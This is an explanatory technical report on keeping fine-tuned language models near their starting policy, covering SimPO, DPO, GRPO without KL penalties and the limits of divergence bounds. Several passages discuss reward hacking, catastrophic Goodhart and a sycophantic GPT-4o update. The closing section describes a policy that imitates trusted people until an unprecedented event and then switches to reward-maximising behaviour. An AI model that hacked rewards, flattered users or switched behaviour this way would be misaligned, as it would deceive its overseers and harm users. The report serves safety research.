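# What keeps a fine-tuned model close to its starting point when training uses no reference policy

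## Reference policies, and training without one

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, suit people's preferences or solve problems with checkable answers, but it can also change the model in unintended ways. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy. Some methods don't use a reference policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed one such method in *SimPO*, found that their models stayed fairly close to the starting model anyway, and offered a brief explanation. This report starts from that explanation.

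A language model takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to each possible response $y$. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. In reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, such a rule for choosing outputs is called a policy and written $\pi(y\mid x)$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$. The initial model is the model before a given training stage, so the model that one stage produces is the initial model for the next.

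*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this later training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of good example responses to prompts. Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, as judged by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses, a rule checks them (for example, against a known answer or by running a program's tests), and training makes the ones that pass more likely.

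The classical form of preference fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also trains on the model's own responses, but its reward comes from a second network. This reward model learns from preference pairs to give each response a score $r(x,y)$, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference in score:

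$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

### Measuring the distance

The standard measure of how far apart two policies lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order of the two distributions matters, as a case with only two possible responses shows. Suppose the initial model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves A to 0.9. Then

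$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{initial}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{initial}\,\|\,\text{trained}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

If training raises A's probability further, to 0.99, KL(trained || initial) rises to 0.64 and KL(initial || trained) to 1.61. As B's probability approaches zero, the first levels off at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while the second grows without limit. The first is the reverse KL, which RLHF normally penalises, and the second is the forward KL. The reverse KL is fairly small when a model abandons an answer it used to give half the time, but large, as Lambert notes, when the model puts substantial probability where the reference had almost none.

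### Where the reference enters

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual RLHF objective:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the current model's responses. The second is an explicit divergence penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. The textbook's reason for the penalty is that a model trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice, the training code passes each generated token through both models, takes the difference of the two log-probabilities and subtracts $\beta$ times that difference from the reward, so the frozen copy has to stay in memory and run throughout training. At $\beta = 0$ only the average reward remains, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement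 Learning* (2026) observes that the objective then makes no reference to the base model, "opening the door to catastrophic forgetting".

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, reaches the same objective without a reward model. The policy that maximises it has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability that the model in training gives a response, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the one the reference policy gives it. With the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$, the loss on a dataset of pairs is

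$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big] - \beta\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The reference policy now appears only in the second bracket. For each pair, that bracket is a fixed number, equal to the gap in log-probability between winner and loser at the start of training. DPO trains the model to exceed that gap. The loss does not directly constrain responses outside the pair, and it has no separate penalty for distance from the reference policy. In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) similarly write that the KL constraint in DPO holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the model on its way there.

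### The SimPO loss

Meng and colleagues took the reference out altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)$$

Here $\bar\ell_\theta(y)$ is $\ell_\theta(y)$ divided by the number of tokens in the response, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. A constant $\gamma$, the target margin, replaces the starting gap that DPO used for each pair. $\beta$ still scales the difference, but it no longer weights a divergence penalty. Two models that give the same probabilities to the pairs receive the same loss, even if they started from different places.

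SimPO dropped the reference model partly because DPO trains the ratio of the model's probabilities to the reference's, while generation uses only the model's own probabilities. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the losing response still had the higher average log-probability. The other motive was to reduce run time and memory use. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 processors, SimPO cut run time by roughly 20% and peak memory per processor by about 10% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. Meng and colleagues concede that DPO can match the memory figure if the programmer runs the reference model's computations separately from training.

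The table lists four objectives that predate SimPO and can be computed from the trained model alone. In the table, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ stand for $\ell_\theta(y_w)$ and $\ell_\theta(y_l)$, $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the corresponding averages, and $p$ stands for $e^{\bar\ell}$.

| Objective | Term that separates the pair | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | $-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\big)$ | $-\bar\ell_w$ |
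| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w - \beta\ell_l)$ | $-\lambda\,\ell_w$ |
| SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\;\delta - \ell_w + \ell_l)$ | $-\lambda\,\ell_w$ |
| RRHF (a ranking loss) | $\max(0,\;\bar\ell_l - \bar\ell_w)$ | $-\lambda\,\ell_w$ |

Each of the four methods keeps an SFT anchor, a supervised loss on the winning response. SimPO has none, so it is a better test of what keeps a model close to its starting point without a reference policy. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later also removed the margin and the scale, leaving a loss that lowers $p_l - p_w$. Raheja and Pochhi list the target margin as SimPO's form of regularisation, but in SimPO's experiments too large a margin made the model worse.

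Meng and colleagues credit a combination of factors for keeping the model close to its starting point: a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many domains and tasks, and the "intrinsic robustness" of large language models, which lets them learn new data without losing old knowledge. The learning rates were between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, compared with $2\times10^{-5}$ in the supervised stage for the base models, and training made a single pass over the data. A developer can vary the learning rate and the dataset and observe the effect. Intrinsic robustness is harder to use, since it comes close to restating the result that the models forgot little.

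The evidence that SimPO keeps a model close to its starting point comes from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point during training, using winning responses from a held-out set. They plot the divergence for several values of $\beta$ and describe SimPO's as "reasonably small". Raising $\beta$ lowered the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, but more sharply for DPO at the higher values, so DPO's reference seems to have an effect that SimPO's scale factor does not. In this setting a smaller $\beta$ could also give better chat scores despite the larger divergence, and they suggest that staying close to a weak reference may not be worth much. The measurement covers only good answers supplied by the dataset, and a model could diverge little on those even if its own writing had changed.

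They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they caution that a model with no explicit tie to the reference could in principle hack its reward, reaching a low loss while its output degenerates.

### Reinforcement learning with the coefficient at zero

Since 2025, omitting the reference policy has also become common in training reasoning models. Many recipes for these models build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and the update favours those that score above the group's average. The original GRPO loss also includes a KL term with a reference policy. Lambert lists RAGEN, Magistral, OpenReasonerZero and Skywork OR-1 among the projects that removed this term, and warns that such a list is incomplete because papers do not include every detail of the training.

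Several reports say they removed the reference policy to give the trained policy more freedom. *MiMo* (2025), on Xiaomi's reasoning model, says that the removal unleashed the policy's full potential without making training less stable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice, citing GLM-4.5 and two revisions of GRPO (DAPO and Dr GRPO). It adds that the removal allows less restricted updates and did not lead to over-optimization or instability.

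Others dropped the reference model to save hardware. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained on two H100s, which could not hold both the policy and a reference model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that under GRPO the policy "diverges substantially regardless", even with a penalty, so keeping a copy of the reference model was not worth the resources. If that is right, the explicit penalty, as people had been using it, was not keeping the model close to its starting point. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its objective but lists its coefficient as 0.0, so the formula in a paper is a poor guide to what the training run did.

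*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a more principled argument. A learned reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it saw in training, and the KL term keeps the policy in that region. When a rule can check the answer, there is no learned reward model to become unreliable, so the KL term may be unnecessary and may even hold the policy back. Lambert gives a similar explanation, that runs became longer and the rewards harder to over-optimize.

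The argument is sound for the purpose it describes, but a penalty may also preserve abilities that the reward never tests, and an accurate check on mathematics answers does not protect those abilities. The justifications in *MiMo* and *Olmo 3* concern reward and stability, not the model's other abilities. *APO* (2025) examined the effect on those abilities in models that handle images as well as text. The model trained without the KL penalty did better than the one trained with it at most steps on MathVista, a visual reasoning benchmark, but scored consistently lower on general benchmarks. The reasoning of the model without the penalty also degraded gradually during training, which *APO* attributes to forgetting.

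Some recent methods still train with a reference policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term but corrects GRPO's estimator for it, which could produce very large, noisy updates. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on log-ratios to a frozen reference. Lambert reports that most implementations of RLHF, where the reward is learned, still use a KL penalty in 2026.

### No reference, no pull, no measurement

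When the loss contains no reference policy, and so no KL penalty, something else may still keep the model near its starting point. The distance it has moved can be measured whether or not anything restrains it.

When a loss does include a reference policy, that reference can change during training. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), the reference starts as the initial model, and the training code shifts it towards the current parameters at regular intervals. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference during training with keeping the original reference and gradually weakening the penalty. Weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. A penalty with a moving reference slows the model's drift, but it pulls the model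 towards a recent version of itself rather than towards its starting point.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch in its controlled experiments, so there is no initial model worth protecting. The KL penalty in its GRPO baseline keeps the model close to the snapshot that generated the latest batch of responses. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse. This is good evidence that large steps away from the model that generated the data are dangerous, but it isn't evidence about anchoring a capable model to its starting point.

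Clipping, which many recipes keep after they drop the KL term, can also be mistaken for a constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. It limits the ratio between the model's current probabilities and those of the snapshot that generated the samples. This keeps each update small, but the snapshot moves along with the model, so many small updates can still take the model far from where it started. *DeepTool* describes clipping as a guard against excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the ratio in its printed loss divides the model's probabilities by the model's own current ones. The reference policy appears only in the term whose coefficient is zero.

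Training can move a model very little even when the loss has no reference policy. Small learning rates, early stopping, low-rank updates and training on the model's own samples can all have this effect, and such features are collectively called implicit conservatism. A small learning rate limits how far the model moves in a given number of steps, but it does not pull the model back toward its starting point.

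Researchers can measure a model's KL divergence from a reference policy without penalizing it during training. Meng and colleagues trained without a reference and still computed the divergence from one. Lambert reports that researchers watch this figure during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. A team that discards the frozen copy of the initial model to save memory loses the measurements the penalty would have provided during training, but it can load the initial model afterwards and measure the divergence then.

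The distance matters because it may bring two kinds of harm. Capability loss, or forgetting, is a fall in performance on tasks outside the new training data, such as the drop on general benchmarks in *APO*. Value drift is an unintended change in the model's dispositions, such as its honesty or its willingness to cause harm. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that left the model extremely sycophantic, a fault that a test of general knowledge would not catch. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model endorsed the claim.

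An average KL divergence might also miss a large change on rare prompts. Suppose training raises a model's chance of complying with a dangerous request from 1% to 99%, and such requests make up one prompt in a thousand. The reverse KL on those prompts is about 4.5 nats, but it adds only 0.0045 nats to the average over all prompts.

Meng and colleagues checked for capability loss with standard benchmarks and found that mathematics scores fell in several settings. They had less evidence about value drift. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, improved after training, but they acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty and that their preference data was mainly about helpfulness.

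## What an explicit divergence penalty guarantees

This section describes how much protection an explicit divergence penalty provides, as a baseline for comparing other sources of conservatism. The penalty's guarantees come from a short mathematical argument about the policy that best trades reward against distance from the reference. Actual training can fall short of this ideal in several ways, and even the ideal policy can be less safe than it looks.

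### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The penalised objective gives each policy the score

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy with the highest score is the closed form that DPO also uses:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

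Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, gives a proof of a few lines. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] + \log Z$$

Multiplying by $-\beta$ and rearranging turns this into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

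The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived the same form in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

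The optimal policy therefore reweights the reference's responses. If two responses differ in reward by 1, their relative probability changes by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Three bounds

The *divergence bound* follows from comparing $\pi^*$ with the reference. The reference pays no penalty, so its score is simply its average reward, and $\pi^*$ must score at least as well. Hence

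$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses this inequality to argue that a preference stage changes how a model retrieves its knowledge more than what it has stored. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1 and the divergence is at most $1/\beta$ nats. The bound also holds for any policy whose penalised score is at least the reference's, so training does not have to reach the optimum.

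The *ratio cap* does depend on the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, $e^{r/\beta}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least 1, so

$$\pi^*(y) \le e^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

No response's probability rises by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that no response's probability falls by more than the same factor. Summing the probabilities of individual responses shows that both limits also hold for events, such as the model complying with a particular dangerous request.

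The *event bound* uses only the divergence. Let an event have probability $q$ under the reference and $p$ after training. Sorting all responses into two groups, those in the event and the rest, cannot increase the KL divergence, so

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The sum $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is never below $-\log 2$, and the term in $\log\frac{1}{1-q}$ is never negative. Replacing the sum with its minimum and dropping that term gives

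$$p \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log 2}{\log(1/q)}$$

This guarantee holds for every policy, however training produced it. It cannot be improved much for rare events. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) shows that, as $q$ shrinks, the highest probability that a fixed KL budget allows approaches the budget divided by $\log(1/q)$.

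The table applies the bounds to an event with a probability of one in a million under the reference, for which $\log(1/q)$ is about 13.8. The coefficients lie between 0.005 and 1, the range that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used in their experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The last column assumes the largest divergence that the divergence bound allows.

| $\beta$ | Ratio cap $e^{1/\beta}$ | Event's limit from the ratio cap | Largest divergence (nats) | Event's limit from that divergence |
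|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% | 1 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.003% | 3.3 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 10 | 77% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | none | 25 | none |
| 0.005 | about $10^{87}$ | none | 200 | none |

For a one-in-a-million event, the ratio cap limits the probability after fine-tuning to about 2% at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.04$ the calculated limit is far above 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound stops being informative when $\beta$ falls below about 0.072.

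A tighter proof would not give a useful bound at the smaller coefficient. In the worst case, the one-in-a-million event earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. The optimal policy under the penalty then gives the event a probability of 2.2% at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.04$.

The bound is tighter than this on many prompts. If the reference model earns the full reward with probability $s$, then $Z$ is at least $s\,e^{1/\beta}$, and no response can be more than $1/s$ times as likely at the optimum as it was under the reference model. On a prompt that the reference model solves half the time, a one-in-a-million response can at most double in probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The guarantee is weakest on prompts that the reference model almost always fails, which are also where training has the most room to improve the model.

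Explicit penalties can have much tighter caps than the exponential one that KL gives. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the probability ratio, to the KL term. For rewards between 0 and 1, the cap becomes $1 + 1/\beta$, which is 11 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 26 at $\beta = 0.04$. At $\beta = 0.04$, the one-in-a-million event could rise to at most 26 in a million.

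### From divergence to average performance

Capability loss is a change in an average, such as the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Pinsker's inequality connects such averages to KL divergence. In the form that *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses, for any quantity $f$ that lies between 0 and $B$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f]\big| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

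Let $f$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 nats limits it to 50. From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit. If the reward could rise by up to one point, combining this inequality with the divergence bound limits the loss of accuracy only when $\beta$ is above 0.5.

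Pinsker's inequality puts the same limit on the change in probability for common and rare events, so it is loose for rare ones. At 0.02 nats, it allows a one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of 10%. The event bound gives 5%, mostly because of the $\log 2$ in its numerator. Solving the two-group inequality numerically gives about 0.3%.

### Training that misses the optimum

The ratio cap applies to $\pi^*$, but training may stop short of $\pi^*$ or go past it. A policy can be close to $\pi^*$ in an ordinary sense and still have a large divergence from the reference. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes a policy that matches $\pi^*$ except for a small probability $\epsilon$, which it places on a response that the reference never gives. Its divergence from the reference is infinite, however small $\epsilon$ is. Language models give every response some probability,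 so in practice the divergence is finite, but it can still be large. Putting 1% of the probability on a response whose log-probability under the reference is −500 adds about 5 nats to the divergence.

Bhatnagar tested whether a trained model resembles the optimal policy for a KL-penalized reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy raises the log-odds of a correct output by the same amount, $1/\beta$, on every prompt. Bhatnagar compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had trained using a form of GRPO and a small KL penalty. Each model generated 32 images for each of 398 prompts.

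The log-odds rose by 1.80 on average, which multiplies the odds by about six, but the rise varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. The gains were larger where the original model was weaker. A uniform shift of 1.80 would have given an accuracy of 61.5%, but the trained model reached 68.0%. Bhatnagar lists three reasons why the theory might not fit: the training code applied the penalty at each step of image generation rather than to finished images, the reward was a graded score, and training stopped before the optimum. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of samples, which changes the objective to which the bounds apply. The experiment covers only one image model, but language-model training often shares the last two of these features.

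Training can also overshoot. Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained Llama 3 8B on synthetic text about a set of stories, then ran DPO to help it answer questions from memory. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy under standard DPO fell from 52.8% at its best checkpoint to 47.0% at the end. Accuracy under their own variant of DPO fell by a similar amount, from 56.6% to 50.6%. Part of the drop under standard DPO came from badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge. Halving the learning rate while keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 cut both drops to less than 1.5 points, so $\beta$ alone did not determine how far the model moved.

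### Prompts outside the training set

Each bound so far applies either to a single prompt on which training computes the penalty or to an average over such prompts. In the objective Shah and colleagues give, as in standard RLHF, the reward and the KL term are both averages over the training prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the loss contains no term for the model's response to a request for medical advice.

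Staying close on mathematics may also keep the model close on other prompts, because the same parameters produce both sets of responses, but this depends on how the network generalises and does not follow from the KL formula. A developer could compute the penalty on unrelated prompts too, since it needs no reward, though this would require generating more text. The guarantee would then extend to those prompts but not to any others.

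### Estimates with the wrong gradient

Nobody can sum over every possible response to compute a KL divergence exactly, so training code estimates it from the responses that the model writes. Let $u$ be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's probability for it. Shah and colleagues compare two common estimators:

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

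Averaged over the model's own samples, both estimators give the correct divergence, but this does not ensure that training moves the model in the correct direction. Changing the parameters changes the estimate for a given response and how often the model writes that response. The true gradient includes both effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency, and adding it to the loss captures only the change in the estimate.

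For $K_1$, the change in the estimate averages to zero, so only the change in how often each token is sampled contributes to the expected gradient. Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward is therefore correct, while adding it to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero and contributes only noise. Adding $K_3$ to the loss, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of a forward KL divergence at each token, although the objective is written with the reverse KL.

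The difference can be large. Suppose responses are one token long and, as before, a one-in-a-million response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the reverse KL, the optimum gives the rare response a probability of 2.2%. Under the forward KL, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives about 90%. The forward KL is better at preserving old responses, because none can become more than about 11 times rarer, compared with 22,000 times under the reverse KL. A penalty with GRPO's gradient may therefore protect well against forgetting but let a rare dangerous behaviour become much more common than the reverse KL would.

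Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with $K_1$ or $K_3$ in either the reward or the loss, at several values of $\beta$. With $K_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty. With $K_3$ in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. The other two combinations were stable, and $K_1$ in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, did better than $K_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%), so the results do not show that a correct gradient mainly helps to preserve other abilities.

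These results come from training on samples generated by the current model. Large runs often use samples from a slightly older version, and Shah and colleagues note that all four combinations then have biased gradients. Even so, the two stable combinations kept training on older samples steady in cases where it failed without a penalty.

### What DPO restrains

DPO shares its optimum with penalised reinforcement learning, but it trains on a fixed set of responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, examined what kind of restraint this gives. Let $\rho$ be the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between a pair's winner and loser. Near the start of training, where $\rho$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

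$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The middle term pushes winners above losers. DPO's restraint is the last term, which discourages large changes in the gap. It differs from a KL penalty in two ways.

DPO's squared term is averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the reverse KL also comes from a squared log-ratio, but averaged over the current model's own responses. A KL penalty therefore responds when the model begins to write something that appears nowhere in the dataset, while DPO's squared term does not. The squared term also depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair. The model can lower the probability of both by the same factor, and move the lost probability to responses outside the dataset, without changing $\rho$.

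The squared term is also accurate only for small changes. As $\rho$ grows, the gradient of the full DPO loss weakens but keeps increasing $\rho$ and never reduces it. In a three-response example, this drives the probability of one response towards 1. A related method, IPO (identity preference optimization), uses a squared loss throughout, which reduces the gap once it exceeds its target.

Tang and colleagues constructed a case in which the two kinds of restraint have different effects. The reference and the data distribution are both mixtures of three bell curves, and the model is a copy of the reference that training can only shift left or right. The squared term has several local minima, some far from the reference, so reducing it step by step can leave the model at one of those distant points.

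They then measured both quantities while training language models to summarise text. With a large $\beta$, the squared term and the KL divergence rose together. With a small $\beta$, the squared term grew quickly and the relationship became unclear. Even where the two rose together, the divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 while the squared term, which DPO controls, ranged from about 0.03 to 3, so a small change in the squared term could mean a large change in divergence. Training always starts at the reference, where the two agree best. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline training can limit the KL divergence, but with more difficulty.

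### When the reward has extreme errors

Better engineering might overcome the objections so far. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raise one that applies even when the policy's divergence is tiny and measured exactly. They write the reward used in training as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is an error. Their result depends on how often the reward takes extreme values under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

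With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. It can do this by raising the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ to the average. For example, let the chance of a reward above $t$ be $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, and take $t$ to be one million. Raising that chance from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds at least about 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. A higher threshold gives the same gain with even less divergence. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence needed for the same gain would stay near 10 nats however high the threshold.

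If the true value is not heavy-tailed, a divergence near zero also keeps its average under the policy close to its average under the reference. The policy then earns an enormous reward but is no more useful than the model it started from, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This is mainly a failure to improve. The event bound still holds, so a near-zero divergence keeps rare events from becoming common. But the ratio cap no longer applies, because it requires bounded rewards. With a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite and the optimal policy in the formula does not exist.

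The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing. But they expect trouble if a developer holds the divergence fixed. In their informal model, a policy that already exploits the reward gains more by letting ordinary quality fall than by exploiting the reward less often.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, although one plot of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards found only sequences with modest rewards that Llama would almost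 never write. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

The evidence for these reward models is against the heavy-tailed case. It is not conclusive, because Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed total reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. They suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward to avoid the problem. A checker that awards 0 or 1 already gives a bounded reward, so the objection about heavy tails does not apply to it.

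A KL penalty can fail to preserve true value even when the reward error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true value if that value has no upper limit, the value and the error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. They believe real reward models violate independence. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only when the value is middling. Selecting for extreme rewards then favours middling responses with large positive errors, and the average true value returns to its starting level. Earlier experiments had found that true quality falls after too much optimisation against a learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this to such dependence. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

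### When the reference is only a prediction

A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference, which is useful for safety only if the reference is safe. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that has learned to predict the behaviour of people the developer trusts. The hope is that a model close to the reference will also behave like those people.

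KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a trained model can be close to the reference, and the reference close to the trusted people, while the model is far from the trusted people. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the reference gives it a probability of 0.5% but otherwise matches them. A trained model that copies the reference exactly has zero divergence from it, and the divergence of the trusted people from the reference is about 0.005 nats. But the divergence of the trained model from the trusted people is infinite, because the model sometimes does what they never do.

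Cohen and colleagues then prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of the trusted people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any explanation, there is an alternative that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. The alternative's program needs only a few extra instructions to describe the event and the goal. Until the event occurs, both explanations fit the data equally well, so the predictor must keep giving the alternative some weight.

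A policy trained against this predictor can wait for the event and then switch. Its KL penalty depends on the length of the extra instructions, so it is small if the event and the goal are simple to describe. More training data does not reduce the weight of rivals about events absent from the data. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented events appear in it and stop being unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extremely slowly.

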